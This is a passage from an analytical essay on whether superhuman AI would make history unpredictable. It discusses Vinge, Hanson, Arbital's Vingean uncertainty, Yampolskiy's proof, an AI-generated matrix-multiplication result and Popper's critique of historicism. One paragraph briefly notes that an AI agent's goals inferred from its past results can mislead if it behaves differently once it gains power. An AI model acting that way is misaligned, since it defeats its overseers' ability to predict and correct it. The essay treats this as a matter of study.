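Vinge conceded that he had no "killer argument" against Hanson and fell back on the milder claim that superhuman intelligence would bring forms of progress "qualitatively less understandable than advances of the past". His intuition still favoured the strong version, but he said that a view like Hanson's had come to seem increasingly plausible to him over the previous five or ten years.

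He even described a superhuman mind that he found "fairly imaginable". He pointed out that most of what goes on in a human mind is unconscious, and that the conscious part is probably small. A superhuman mind might have a conscious part no greater than a person's but base its decisions on vastly better unconscious work, much like a human with extraordinarily good intuition. People could presumably talk to it and understand what it had decided, even if neither they nor it could give the full reasons.

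Vinge also attached a 1996 essay to his replies as one "possible flavor of unknowability". In it, he wrote that the later world would in a sense be beyond human knowing, but he looked for hints about it in bacteria and companies. Bacteria of very different kinds exchange genes, and companies merge and break up while most of the people in them carry on. He made a tentative but rather specific forecast of minds that would join to work on a hard problem and split up afterwards, so that the losers of a competition would go on taking part.

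Hanson replied that he was mostly satisfied that Vinge did not literally mean "unknowable", although Vinge still liked the word for some reason. By the end of the debate, Hanson had decided that Vinge's singularity meant little more than big changes when superhumans arrive. That is slightly unfair, because "qualitatively less understandable" implies that these changes would differ in kind from earlier ones. But this milder claim can't support premise 4, the conclusion that nobody can forecast human affairs after superhuman intelligence arrives, because forecasters could still predict a good deal about progress that was harder to understand than any before it.

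Vinge's retreat didn't last. In a 2008 interview published in *Remembering Vernor Vinge* (Orban, 2024), he called himself "more strongly on the side of the event horizon" than most people and returned to his goldfish comparison. He allowed that the point might be moot if people became smarter along the way. Moravec had told him much the same in 1982, saying that he intended to "ride that curve" and would find it quite clear what was going on. Neither this possibility nor Kurzweil's hope that enhanced people will keep up would help anyone who has to forecast beforehand.

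During the 1998 debate, Yudkowsky complained, reasonably, that much of the argument came down to "battling analogies", which nobody could resolve. Twain could understand a world he would never have predicted, and the butterfly predicts people it can't understand, but neither example shows whether humans would be like Twain, the butterfly, or neither. It helps to ask instead exactly what people would be unable to know.

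### What "unpredictable" can mean

Suppose that a superhuman machine sets out to rid the world of malaria. People might be ignorant of several different things:

- The actions: whether the machine will alter mosquitoes, design a vaccine or do something that nobody has thought of.
- The outcome: whether malaria will disappear, and what else will change as a result.
- The reasons: why the chosen method works, and why the machine preferred it to the others.
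- The experience: what it will be like to live in the world that the machine leaves behind.

People can be ignorant of one of these and well informed about the rest. For more than a century, doctors who gave general anaesthetics knew what to administer and what would happen, but not why it worked. A couple expecting their first child may know the birth date to within about two weeks but have very little idea what being parents will be like.

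Bostrom similarly argued in 1998 that someone might know that the world after superhuman intelligence would contain as much pleasure as possible, and still be unable to imagine how that much pleasure would feel. He accepted that in this sense superhuman minds could be as incomprehensible to people as people are to goldfish. But he thought people might still usefully predict much of what those minds would do.

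Mark Twain could not have worked out how a computer operates, but he could have understood an explanation, whereas a goldfish could not. Vinge's analogy is an argument that humans would be like the goldfish, unable to understand a greater intelligence's reasons even when told them. Premise 4, however, requires that humans be unable to know the outcomes.

A deeper kind of ignorance is not knowing which actions and outcomes are possible. A mailing-list post from July 1998 pointed out that people in 1798 couldn't predict how 1898 would turn out, and that people in 1898 did no better with 1998. According to the post, Vinge was worried about something new, "being unable to imagine possibilities at all". Forecasters can assign probabilities to possibilities only if they can list them.

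### Predicting the winner but not the moves

Chess is the clearest example of how someone can know an outcome without knowing the actions that will lead to it. *Vingean uncertainty*, an article on Arbital, a website that explains ideas in AI alignment, uses the example of Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in a 1997 match. Anyone who could always predict Deep Blue's moves could play as well as Deep Blue by making those moves. Its programmers played much worse than it did, so they can't have known its moves in advance. But they knew it would try to win, and a club player facing it could be almost certain of losing.

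Arbital uses the term "Vingean uncertainty" for being unable to predict a smarter agent's particular actions but able to predict that it will reach its goal. Confidence about the result grows with the gap in ability. Under the Elo rating system, for example, a player rated 400 points above an opponent should score about 91% of the available points, and a player rated 800 points above should score about 99%.

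#### Why a list of likely moves is not enough

Arbital explains why giving every possible move a probability is not enough to predict the result of a game. Suppose Deep Blue has 20 legal moves and the club player, who has no idea which it will choose, gives each a probability of 5%. These forecasts are perfectly calibrated, because exactly one in every 20 moves the player considers will be the one Deep Blue makes. A second, hypothetical program, RandomBlue, picks its moves at random using the club player's probabilities. On any single turn, the player gives the same probabilities to both programs' moves, but expects to lose to Deep Blue and beat RandomBlue.

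Better chess knowledge doesn't remove the problem. Suppose the player recognises most bad moves and gives the remaining bad ones a combined probability of 10% on each turn. RandomBlue will then play a 40-move game without a bad move only about 1.5% of the time.

A move that the player thought unlikely also affects the player's chances differently against the two programs. If RandomBlue makes one, the lottery has probably picked a bad move, and the player's chances improve. The player's chances get worse if Deep Blue makes one, because it rated that move above every other, including the one the player thought best, so its search has probably found something the player missed.

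The player's beliefs about the result therefore contain information that is missing from the list of probabilities. A perfect reasoner could recover that information by following every line of play to the end, but no human can. Likewise, someone who tried to forecast the world after superhuman intelligence by listing a machine's possible next actions, with a probability for each, would in effect be forecasting RandomBlue.

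#### What the forecaster has to know

To predict that Deep Blue will win, a forecaster must know its goal and the rules that determine what counts as winning and what each side may do. The goal must also be achievable. Developers built the chess engine Leela Piece Odds to beat humans even when it starts without one or more of its pieces. But no engine could save a lone king from a queen and a rook if its opponent knew the basic checkmate. In noughts and crosses, where people already know the best play, even the most intelligent opponent imaginable could at best draw against someone who plays correctly.

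The forecaster can't make this prediction without knowing the goal. Suppose an opponent as strong as Deep Blue might be trying to win, to lose, or to keep the game going for as long as possible. The result would depend almost entirely on its goal. A good club player facing a beginner wouldn't need to know the beginner's goal to predict the result, because the beginner would lose regardless. Greater intelligence therefore makes outcomes easier to predict for people who know the goal and harder for people who don't.

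One way to learn an agent's goal is to study its design. Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* notes that whoever builds an agent smarter than themselves must approve the design without knowing exactly what the agent will do. Deep Blue's programmers could approve its design with some confidence because they had written the procedure it used to search for good moves. Developers train today's neural networks on examples and feedback, and can't identify a goal by examining the trained network in the same way.

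Forecasters could also look at what the agent has achieved so far. If one simple description fits the results of all its past actions, they might expect it to fit future results too. That is a reasonable guess, but it can be wrong if the agent behaves differently once it has more power or faces a new situation.

People can sometimes recognise a good way of achieving a goal without knowing what the goal is. In another of Arbital's examples, people find a giant alien machine with metal pipes and superconducting cables. They might guess that the pipes are metal to keep their shape and that the cables carry power efficiently, without knowing what the power is for. They would learn that the machine's makers were competent, but not whether the machine was a hospital or a weapon.

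Outside games, people may not know all the rules either. *Unpredictability of AI* (Yampolskiy, 2019) discusses what Arbital calls strong cognitive uncontainability, which applies when an agent knows facts that people don't and can use them in ways that people wouldn't recognise in advance as successful. One argument for expecting this is that people in the tenth century couldn't have anticipated everything that people in the twentieth could do, even though they belonged to the same species. The risk is greatest in areas such as human psychology, where people have often been surprised by what works. Chemists, by contrast, know the rules of their field well enough to be confident that no agent, however smart, could turn lead into gold with ordinary chemical reactions.

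Human affairs also have more than two players. If two superhuman machines of equal strength had opposite goals, a forecaster who knew both goals still could not predict which machine would succeed, just as a spectator could not predict the winner of a match between two copies of Deep Blue.

### What Yampolskiy proved

Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, wanted to replace the analogies with a proof. He defines unpredictability as people's inability to "precisely and consistently predict" the specific actions of an intelligent system, even if they know its final goals. He argues by contradiction. If a person could accurately predict a superintelligence's decisions, that person could make the same decisions and would therefore be as smart as the superintelligence. But a superintelligence is by definition smarter than any person, so nobody can accurately predict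 its decisions.

This is a general form of the chess argument. Someone who can predict the machine's decisions must be as smart as the machine only if those decisions require its greater intelligence. A person of ordinary intelligence could easily predict a superintelligence that only paid a bill on the first of each month.

The proof also has to assume a time limit. A reader on Arbital asked whether a person could predict Deep Blue's moves by doing all its calculations on paper. In principle they could, but Deep Blue examined about 200 million positions a second, so a person who checked one position every second, day and night, would need more than six years to reproduce one second of its search. A person could also get the answer quickly by running a second copy of the program, without understanding chess. The proof must therefore assume that people have no such help and have to predict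 the decision before it is made.

The proof rules out only predicting every decision. Someone who correctly predicted 99 decisions out of every 100 might still be far less capable than the machine, because the one they missed could be the decision that won the game. Yampolskiy accepts this, writing that unpredictability does not make "better-than-random statistical analysis" impossible, and that people may be able to predict an overall outcome without predicting all the steps.

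Yampolskiy has therefore shown that unaided people cannot predict, in time, every decision of a smarter system that is making full use of its intelligence. This result follows almost directly from the definition. It supports premise 3, read as a claim about particular actions, but not premise 4.

He also appeals to limits on computation in general. Rice's theorem, for example, implies that no single method can determine for every possible program whether it will behave in a given way. But the theorem applies to all programs, intelligent or not, and it doesn't prevent people from analysing a particular program. Some processes are so complex that nobody can predict every detail without running them. Yet Yampolskiy reports that Israeli and Goldenfeld found they could predict the large-scale behaviour of some of these processes while ignoring the small-scale details.

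Yampolskiy's conclusion that completely safe AI will be impossible forever needs more support than unpredictability. People can be sure of some things about an agent without knowing what it will do next. Kasparov couldn't predict Deep Blue's moves, but he knew it would never move a bishop straight up the board. Yampolskiy would have to show that nobody could place limits this firm on a superintelligence in the real world. He may be right, but the evidence would have to come from engineering and security.

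### A test from mathematics

One of the best small-scale tests of premise 3 so far involves multiplying matrices, which are grids of numbers. Multiplying two grids with n rows and n columns by the usual method takes about n³ multiplications. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a method that needs only about n^2.81 operations, and others have since lowered the exponent further. It can't go below 2, because the answer contains n² numbers.

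By 2024 researchers had brought the exponent of matrix multiplication down to about 2.371, and many expected the true value to be 2. Quanta Magazine's *Matrix Multiplication Inches Closer to Mythic Goal* (2021) reported that opinions on this came down to "a sense of how the world should be". Maier (2026) explains in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* that on 24 November 2026 OpenAI released an AI-generated proof that the exponent is exactly 9/4. For grids with 10,000 rows and columns, n^(9/4) is ten times n², and the gap widens with larger grids.

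The experts had been wrong about mathematics, though, rather than about the AI, and a human proof that the exponent was 9/4 would have surprised them just as much. The case does show a limit of Vingean uncertainty, because knowing an AI's goal doesn't reveal the answer when the goal is to discover it. Someone who knew what the AI was working on, and trusted its ability, might have predicted that it would settle the question, but not what the answer would be.

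#### How well people understood the proof

Mathematicians did much better at understanding the result than at predicting it. On 2 October, OpenAI released a proof that matrix multiplication methods exist with exponents arbitrarily close to 9/4, but the proof did not construct one. On 27 October, Shpilka's (2026) *Exposition of OpenAI’s Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)* explained the result and supplied an explicit method. Three days later, Pass's (2026) *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings* gave a self-contained proof that builds the method from simpler parts. It developed one of the AI's constructions, which replaces many multiplications of polynomials with fewer, into a general technique.

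According to Maier, three other mathematicians (Amanov, van den Berg and Zuiddam) then extended the result to every number system in which division works as usual. They also showed that this kind of argument could never get below 9/4. All of these people understood the AI's idea well enough to simplify it, extend it or find its limits, so they were not in the goldfish's position.

The November proof, which shows that no method can beat 9/4, is 111 pages long and harder to understand. It assumes a faster method exists and uses it to compress certain networks of simple operations repeatedly, until they are smaller than another theorem allows. Maier thought specialists would still have to work through the main part of the proof.

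But people could know that the proof was correct without understanding it. OpenAI also wrote it for Lean, a program that checks whether each step of a proof follows from the ones before. *GCY's audit of OpenAI's ω = 9/4 & element distinctness circuit bridge* (Go Check Yourself, 2026) reports that the group rebuilt all 592 modules of the Lean version and ran them through two different checkers without an error. Maier found that the statement Lean checks is short and readable. A person can therefore know exactly what the AI proved, and that it is true, before anyone can clearly explain why.

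People can check a proof without knowing everything that is in it. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI's AI Quietly Solved a 1970s Maths Problem*, reports that the November paper contained a second major result, which nobody at OpenAI had noticed. On the way to 9/4, the AI had to find out how hard it is to tell whether all the items in a list are different, and it proved that the work must grow faster than the length of the list. Earlier proofs about problems of this kind, for circuits made of simple logic gates, had shown only that the work grows in proportion to the length. Two outside mathematicians saw what the proof implied when they read the paper.

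This evidence favours Hanson, at least for the AI systems of 2026, but it is less informative about strongly superhuman minds. The AI learned mathematics from human writing and presented its results in human notation. Mathematics is also unusual because a complete proof includes its full justification, and a simple program can check every step. An AI's advice on a war or a new law would come with no such proof, so people might understand every sentence and still be unable to tell whether the advice was good.

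### When people run out of time

People may also fail to understand AI's work because there is too much of it. The Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC) is a leading conference in theoretical computer science. Its *Explaining the New Policies* warns that AI has made it much easier for authors to write papers that solve important open problems without understanding the problem, the field or why anyone cares. Such authors probably couldn't explain their results well or answer basic questions about them.

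For its 2027 meeting, STOC therefore requires each paper to come with a video of 20 to 30 minutes explaining the work and what is new about it. All authors must be human and take responsibility for the paper, and nobody may be listed on more than five papers. Authors may use AI but must disclose any substantial use.

The rules respond to authors who haven't understood their own papers, not to papers that nobody could understand. The video requirement assumes that a person who has done the work can explain any good result in half an hour. If able authors tried hard and repeatedly failed to explain results that Lean had confirmed, Vinge's goldfish analogy would start to look more apt.

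The number of papers is already a problem. STOC received about 800 submissions in each of the two previous years. The organisers guessed that it would receive 1,200 to 1,600 for 2027, and STOC lists 1,665, even with the limit of five per author. If three people read each paper, each of the 99 programme committee members would have about 50 to read, compared with about 24 if a committee of the same size had handled 800. Members can share the work with outside reviewers and use AI to help. The organisers also expected many of the extra papers to be mediocre, so the count is a better measure of how easy writing has become than of how many new ideas there are to understand.

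Still, if AI produces good ideas faster than people can absorb them, people could lose track of what it is doing even if they could understand each idea individually. Vinge's weakly superhuman minds would pose an extreme form of this problem. The mailing-list post from July 1998 suggested that by the time people understood a superhuman mind in detail, their understanding might be out of date. It compared this to an old computer chip trying to break codes that a much newer chip changes every day.

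## Why future knowledge limits any forecast of history

Vinge argued that superhuman intelligence would make the future unpredictable. Decades earlier, the philosopher Karl Popper had argued that nobody could predict the long-run course of history because it depends on discoveries that people have not yet made. If Popper was right, proponents of the singularity hypothesis have to explain how superhuman intelligence would make long-range forecasts even less reliable.

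### Popper's argument

Popper used the name historicism for the view that history follows laws or trends that allow long-range prediction. One of his main targets was Marxism, which held that capitalism must give way to socialism. He had developed most of his objections by 1935, but thought they showed only that historicism was a poor method. In the 1957 preface to *The Poverty of Historicism*, which *Can we predict the future course of history?* quotes, he said he had now refuted it "for strictly logical reasons". The refutation has five steps:

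1. The growth of human knowledge strongly influences human history.
2. Nobody can use rational or scientific methods to predict how scientific knowledge will grow.
3. Therefore, nobody can predict the future course of human history.
4. Therefore, no theory of history can make predictions in the way that theoretical physics does.
5. Historicism aims at such a theory, so it collapses.

Popper thought that even people who see ideas as by-products of material conditions had to accept premise 1. In *Popper’s Argument against Spengler’s “Historicism”*, McDonough (2021) illustrates the step to the conclusion with Thomas Malthus, who predicted that a growing population would soon run out of food. Malthus could not have known what people would later learn about farming and birth control, and the mass starvation he expected did not happen.

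Popper held premise 2 because, if knowledge grows at all, "we cannot anticipate today what we shall know only tomorrow". Anyone who could state next year's discovery in full, with the evidence for it, would already have made it.

Popper admitted that this was not a proof, but said he had one, which he published in 1982 in *The Open Universe*. He concluded that no scientist or calculating machine can scientifically predict its own future results. For example, if a computer works out today what it will conclude tomorrow by going through all of tomorrow's reasoning, it has reached the conclusion a day early rather than predicted it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*, he held that the same limit applies to a whole society.

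### How much the argument rules out

Mises Wire's *Popper and the Course of History* objects that premise 2 is true only by definition, because Popper counts something as future knowledge only if nobody has it now. A professor could similarly tell a class that they can't know the answers to questions they don't know the answers to, which is true but doesn't show that the exam contains any such questions.

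The objection is correct, but it weakens Popper's argument only slightly. His conclusion becomes an empirical claim instead of a logically proven one, and the evidence for it is strong. Rescher (2012), in *The problem of future knowledge*, gives the example of Louis Pasteur, who accidentally injected some chickens with a weak culture of cholera. They fell ill, recovered, and later survived a dose that would have killed an ordinary chicken. Pasteur did not foresee this discovery, even though he was studying the disease.

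Premise 2 is more vulnerable to the objection that people can predict many things about a discovery without knowing its content. Rescher, who largely agrees with Popper, sees no inherent problem in predicting that someone will make a certain discovery. Mises Wire points out that people at the start of the twentieth century predicted television without knowing how to build it.

The timing and effects of discoveries can be predictable too. Chip makers rightly relied on Moore's law for decades, although they had not yet invented many of the methods that would keep it going. The chemist Frederick Soddy speculated about atomic bombs before anyone knew how to make one. But Rescher also reports that the physicist and Nobel laureate Robert Millikan replied that there was very probably no appreciable amount of subatomic energy to tap. Such forecasts are therefore possible, but even experts may not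 recognise a good one.

Popper's conclusion therefore follows only for the parts of history that depend on what the discoveries turn out to be. Similarly, nobody can predict next summer's weather, which strongly influences harvests, but anyone can predict that farmers in the northern hemisphere will harvest wheat then, and an agricultural economist could give a likely range for the amount. Popper partly accepted this point. He wrote that his argument did not rule out predicting what would happen under stated conditions, as economists do, and that it applied only as far as the growth of knowledge influences history.

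Rescher describes a trade-off between precision and certainty in forecasting. Someone who estimates that a tree is 25 feet tall may be quite sure to within five feet, and absolutely sure that it is between an inch and 100 yards. A vague forecast of the next century can be similarly safe, but it may be too vague to be useful.

A defender of Popper could answer that a single unexpected discovery might overturn even a vague forecast, as happened to Malthus. No long-range forecast is certain, but one that might fail can still be much better than a guess. Philosophers have also argued, without appealing to future knowledge, that society is unpredictable in principle. Lohse (2025) examined three of these arguments in *Social Emergence and Unpredictability* and rejected them all. According to one, an organisation's response to a tax reform, for example, depends on an internal history too complex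 for outsiders to know. Lohse replies that sociologists can make rough predictions from stable patterns in how organisations behave. That is a good answer for existing organisations over a few years, but a much weaker one for forecasts of the next century.

### MacIntyre's wheel

The philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre illustrated Popper's argument in *After Virtue* (1981) with a conversation between two people in the Stone Age. One predicts that someone will invent the wheel within ten years, and the other asks what a wheel is. The first person describes the rim, spokes and hub, and then realises that this description amounts to inventing the wheel, so the invention is no longer in the future.

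The example works because a wheel is so simple that describing it is most of the work of inventing it. Someone who describes a complicated invention may still have nearly all of the work left to do. Good described an ultraintelligent machine in 1965, including its large neural network, but nobody knew how to build one. MacIntyre could answer that Good's machine was not radically new, since Good already had the concepts to describe it. MacIntyre's argument applies best to inventions that people can't yet describe.

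MacIntyre listed three other sources of unpredictability:

- Undecided choices: people who are still making up their minds can't predict what they will choose, or how others will respond.
- Strategy: in war, business and politics, people try to predict their opponents while misleading them about their own plans.
- Chance: trivial accidents can affect great events, as when Napoleon had a cold at the Battle of Waterloo.

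MacIntyre's example for strategy was the Battle of Gettysburg, which he had already discussed in a 1972 lecture, according to *Alasdair MacIntyre* (2021). People who replay the battle as a war game know where and when it was fought and which forces took part. The generals in 1863 had to work out their situation while their opponents tried to deceive them.

Lohse gives a more recent example of chance. In November 1989 a spokesman for East Germany's ruling party improvised an answer at a press conference, which led to the sudden opening of the Berlin Wall. Nobody could have predicted that. But Lohse notes that a sceptic could say the developments leading to East Germany's collapse were already far advanced by October. If so, a good forecaster might have predicted the collapse but not its date.

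Popper believed that the world is partly undetermined, more like a cloud than a clock. MacIntyre's four sources of unpredictability do not require this. *Comments on MacIntyre* (2013) notes that MacIntyre's paper on innovation also did not call human affairs undetermined. People could be unable to predict their own discoveries and decisions even if physics fixed them in advance.

MacIntyre accepted that social life is partly predictable. He pointed out that people keep to timetables, that many statistics stay steady from year to year, and that nature and society both contain regular causes and effects. Without these regularities, nobody could carry out a long-term plan.

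### Danto's chronicler

The philosopher Arthur Danto found another obstacle to writing history in advance. In *Analytical Philosophy of History* (1965), he imagined an ideal chronicler who knows everything as it happens, including everyone's thoughts, and writes it all down. In 1618 even this chronicler couldn't write that the Thirty Years' War had begun, because nobody yet knew it would last thirty years.

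Historians often describe events in terms of what came later. For example, nobody who heard von Neumann mention a "singularity" could have known that Vinge would quote the remark in 1993 as a precursor of his own idea. Even complete knowledge of the conversation would not have helped, because the events that made it important had not happened yet.

Danto's point limits forecasts of which events people will later consider important, but not forecasts of the events themselves. Astronomers can predict that Halley's Comet will return in 2061 without knowing what historians will say about that year. Similarly, a forecaster might predict when a machine will first pass some test, but not whether people will later see that event as a turning point.

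### Forecasts that change what they predict

A forecast of human affairs can also alter them. Popper called this the Oedipus effect, after the king in Greek myth whose parents abandoned him because of a prophecy and so helped fulfill it. A forecast can instead help prevent what it predicts. In McDonough's example, Marx predicted that the faults of capitalism would lead to a revolution, but capitalists could read his books and change their practices to avoid one.

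Rescher argues that no one can predict everything, because a forecaster would have to predict the effects of each prediction, then the effects of that second prediction, and so on without end. But an endless series of corrections can still settle on one answer. In 1954, the social scientist Herbert Simon showed that a public forecast can be correct even though people react to it. The economists Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani showed the same in a separate paper that year.

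Suppose some of a candidate's supporters stay home when victory looks certain, so that the candidate's share of the vote is 70% minus one-fifth of the share predicted by a published poll. If the poll predicts 70%, the candidate will get only 56%, but a prediction of 58.3% will be correct. At least one correct prediction exists whenever small changes in the prediction cause only small changes in the result.

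There may be no forecast that stays correct once published if people change their behavior when it passes some threshold. Suppose a disaster has an 80% chance of happening, but the government will cut the chance to 10% if experts publish a figure above 50%. No published figure can then be right, because any figure above 50% makes the true chance 10%, and any other figure leaves it at 80%. The experts can avoid the problem by publishing a conditional forecast, which gives a chance of 80% if the government does nothing and 10% if it acts.

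Forecasts about AI can hasten or delay what they predict. A prediction that superhuman intelligence is close may attract money that speeds up its development, or frighten governments into slowing it down. The researchers who warned in September 2026 about automating AI research asked for permanent inspectors and a way to halt development. If governments follow their advice and no disaster happens, that will not show that the warning was mistaken.

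### A difference of degree or of kind

If history was always hard to predict at long range, superhuman intelligence could make the problem worse in two ways. It could make forecasts fail sooner, which would be a difference of degree, or it could leave people unable to understand events even after they happen, which would be a difference of kind.

| Argument | Why people can't predict | Can they understand afterwards? | What it supports |
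|---|---|---|---|
| Popper's premise 2 | They have not made the discoveries | Yes | Degree |
| MacIntyre's wheel | They lack the concept | Yes, once someone explains it | Degree |
| Danto's chronicler | Later events give the event its meaning | Yes, if they wait | Degree at most |
| Self-affecting forecasts | People react to the forecast | Yes | Degree |
| Vinge's goldfish | Their minds are too limited | No | Kind |

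AI could make the future much less predictable by speeding up research, but the limit on forecasts would still be discoveries that no one can foresee. Suppose forecasters can allow for the next 20 major discoveries in a field but have no idea what follows. If researchers make one such discovery a year, the forecasters can see 20 years ahead. If AI makes research ten times as fast, they can see only two years ahead.

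Rescher comes closer to supporting a difference of kind. He writes that people in earlier periods, however clever, could not even have understood some later discoveries. But he makes an exception for learning the science "from the ground up", which would have let Aristotle understand genetics. Like Vinge's Mark Twain, Aristotle was missing concepts that he could have learned. A difference of kind would require ideas that no human could learn from any teacher.

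*Historicism, Science Fiction, and the Singularity* argues that imagining life among superior AIs requires more scepticism than Popper allowed about people's ability to understand their own history. Its examples are novels by Iain M. Banks and a short story by Bruce Sterling. These can make such a world easier to imagine, but they are not evidence that it would be beyond human understanding. In 2026, mathematicians simplified and extended the AI's matrix multiplication methods. Their work is better evidence, and so far it suggests a difference of degree.

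Popper's proof covers only predictors that try to predict themselves. A teacher can predict fairly well what a class will know by the summer, because the teacher already knows it. A superhuman machine might likewise predict human discoveries that it had already made itself, but it still couldn't predict all of its own future discoveries.

People trying to predict the machine's discoveries would be predicting someone else's knowledge rather than their own, so Popper's proof would not explain why they failed. Vinge therefore needs a separate argument that a lesser mind can't work out what a greater one will find.

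### Singularity forecasting as historicism

Popper's work also poses a problem for people who predict the singularity. According to *Machines of Loving Grace*, Kurzweil claims that his law of accelerating returns proves the singularity is inevitable. Popper thought that mistaking trends for laws was central to historicism, and he named "technical progress" as one of the trends that had inspired it.

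A trend describes what has happened in one place over one period and may stop when conditions change, whereas a law of physics describes what will happen whenever certain conditions hold. Scientists can test a law on new cases, but the history of technology has happened only once. In a passage that appears in Farnam Street's *The Central Mistake of Historicism*, Popper compared this to watching a single caterpillar grow. Even the most careful observation would not help anyone predict that it would become a butterfly.

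*The same old historicism, now on AI* accuses Kurzweil and other futurists of historicism. It accepts that their predictions are worth discussing but objects to presenting them as science. *Appendix L* adds that nobody could ever confirm or disprove Kurzweil's story of intelligence spreading through the universe. That seems right, but his forecast that AI will match people at everything by 2029 is testable.

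#### The forecasters' reply

Singularity forecasters can reply that their forecasts are conditional and based on trends whose causes they know. Popper accepted that some trends have explanations and will continue for as long as the conditions behind them last, but he complained that historicists forget the conditions. He thought a careful forecaster should keep trying to imagine what would make a trend disappear, and he blamed historicists' failure to do this on "a poverty of imagination".

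By this test, several of the forecasters are not historicists in Popper's sense. Chalmers made every premise of his argument conditional on nothing stopping progress, and listed things that might stop it. Ord worked out which conditions would produce a mathematical singularity and which would prevent one. Vinge offered his dates as a personal judgement and considered how the singularity might fail to happen.

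Kurzweil has a plausible mechanism for the trend in computing, but he also assumes that someone will always discover a new technology when the old one reaches its limits. That is a prediction about future knowledge, and its only support is that it has happened before. Kurzweil does worse here than Solomonoff, who at least called the same assumption a "faith". The assumption is weaker still outside computing. Kurzweil ignores the many technologies that have broken his law, according to *review of kurzweil the singularity is near*. The criticism comes without examples, but Thorstad's case of drug research would fit.

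Kurzweil could drop his dates and predict only the general direction of history, as the Soviet theorist Nikolai Bukharin did for Marxism. According to Jordan's *Philosophy and Ideology* (1963), Bukharin said that Marxists could predict the direction of social change but not its timing, because they did not know how fast it would happen. But a forecast without a date is much harder to prove wrong, so Kurzweil deserves credit for giving dates, even if his law can't justify them.

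To use a conditional forecast, people also need to know how likely its conditions are. If a forecast depends on three independent conditions, each with an 80% chance of holding, the chance that all three will hold is about 51%. Popper explained that astronomers can predict eclipses outright because the solar system is isolated, stable and repetitive, so they can safely assume that its conditions will continue. The AI industry, however, depends on investors, governments and chip supplies, and an intelligence explosion would change the industry itself. Forecasters can still make a reasonable estimate of how likely the conditions are, but they will have to use judgement because they cannot deduce it from a law.

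Popper was too strict if he meant that a trend can never support a prediction. Forecasters have relied on Moore's law for decades with good results, and Popper agreed that trends can be useful in practice. *Historical Laws* (1959), a critical review of his book, also objected that he had assembled historicism from pieces of different theories, and that it was often unclear who had held the view he was attacking. Singularity forecasts call for the same caution, because Popper's criticism is fair against anyone who calls the singularity inevitable but not against everyone who draws an exponential curve.

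### Predicting that nobody can predict

The singularity hypothesis is that a certain event will occur and that nobody can predict what comes after it. Taken literally, the second claim contradicts itself, because "nobody will be able to foresee this period" is a prediction about the period. Vinge's claim that the human era will end is also a prediction about it.

A more limited version of the claim is consistent. Anyone can predict that they will be unable to guess next week's lottery numbers. Meteorologists can't forecast the weather on a particular day more than about two weeks ahead, but they can be confident that July will be warmer than January in London. They know how quickly small measurement errors grow, so they can say which forecasts will fail and when. Vinge had no comparable theory. He could reasonably expect many forecasts to fail after superhuman intelligence arrived, but he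 couldn't show that all of them would.

Popper had a milder version of the same problem. His first premise has to hold in the future as well as the past, so he was predicting that knowledge would continue to shape history. He had good evidence for this, but it came from observing a trend.

Vinge cannot easily use Popper's argument to support his own. His first premise, that superhuman intelligence would arrive, was a prediction about future discoveries, because nobody in 1993 knew how to build it. If Popper's argument rules out all predictions about future discoveries, it rules out this premise too. If it rules out only predicting what the discoveries will be, Vinge could reasonably predict that superhuman intelligence would arrive, but other people could then predict some of its effects for the same reason.

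## What can still be forecast beyond superhuman intelligence

Vinge concludes that nobody can forecast human affairs after superhuman intelligence arrives. This follows from premise 3 only if the answer to every question about those affairs depends on what the intelligence does or makes. Several writers have proposed questions whose answers don't depend on this.

None of them gives certainty, but a forecast can be useful without it. The physicist Michael Nielsen made this point in the 1998 debate with the example of the 1996 American presidential election. Nobody could be sure that Bill Clinton would beat Bob Dole, but anyone who followed the campaign could give Clinton a very high chance. For Nielsen, an event is predictable if people have grounds for treating some outcomes as more likely than others. Each question then has its own prediction horizon, the point beyond which forecasters have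 no such grounds. Vinge's conclusion holds only if all of these horizons fall at or before the arrival of superhuman intelligence.

### Whether there would be anything to steer

In 1998, Bostrom raised a practical objection to the claim that the world after superhuman intelligence is completely unpredictable. The claim implies that people know little about that world and cannot learn more. Someone who believed this would have no reason to try to make the transition go well, because they couldn't tell which actions would help. They would have no basis, for example, for deciding who should build the first superhuman machine.

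If nothing could be predicted about what follows superhuman intelligence, that might be a reason to avoid building it, just as a person can refuse a drug they know nothing about. But it could not be a reason to build it one way rather than another. Vinge himself hoped in 1993 that amplifying human minds would be safer than pure AI, which makes sense only if the choice of route has some foreseeable effect.

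Transpolitica defines the singularity partly by outcomes that are "practically impossible to foresee", yet urges people to act early. It argues that people can be sure superhuman intelligence will change the world profoundly without knowing what form the change will take. Similarly, if a terrorist connects a nuclear bomb to a trigger that depends on radioactive decay, anyone can predict that the explosion will be devastating without knowing when it will happen.

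That is true, but it does not answer Bostrom. People want to disarm the bomb because they know what nuclear explosions do to cities. If the device might just as easily cure every disease in the city, knowing only that its effect would be enormous wouldn't tell them whether to disarm it. To steer the transition, people need to know something about the direction of the change as well as its size.

### Limits that apply to every mind

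Nielsen looked first to the laws of physics. A superhuman machine almost certainly can't send a signal faster than light, because special relativity implies that anyone who could do so could also send messages into the past. The nearest star beyond the Sun is a little over four light years away, so a forecaster can say that no probe will reach it within four years of leaving Earth, no matter who designs it.

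People can also discover new limits before the machines arrive. In 1982 two groups of researchers used only facts about quantum mechanics that physicists had known since the 1920s to show that no device can copy an unknown quantum state. Computer scientists have proved that some problems take so many steps that no computer could solve even moderately large examples. But much of this subject is unfinished. For example, no one has yet settled whether every problem with easily checked answers is also easy to solve, a question known as P versus NP.

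Some physical limits will directly affect how people live. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) considers a world whose fusion power stations produce half as much power as the Earth receives in sunlight. The waste heat would warm the planet by tens of degrees, and better-designed power stations would not prevent this.

Forecasts like these are the safest available because they depend only on current physics being roughly right. But physics leaves open most of what people want to know, such as whether a society will be a democracy or a dictatorship. Nielsen was unsure whether anyone could say much about how political and economic institutions would develop, since social scientists had found that hard even in the existing world.

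### What competition selects

If many superhuman agents compete, those best at gaining resources and copying themselves will come to outnumber the rest. A forecaster could use this principle without understanding the agents' thoughts. Bostrom accepted in 1998 that economic rationality would make some of competing agents' behaviour predictable.

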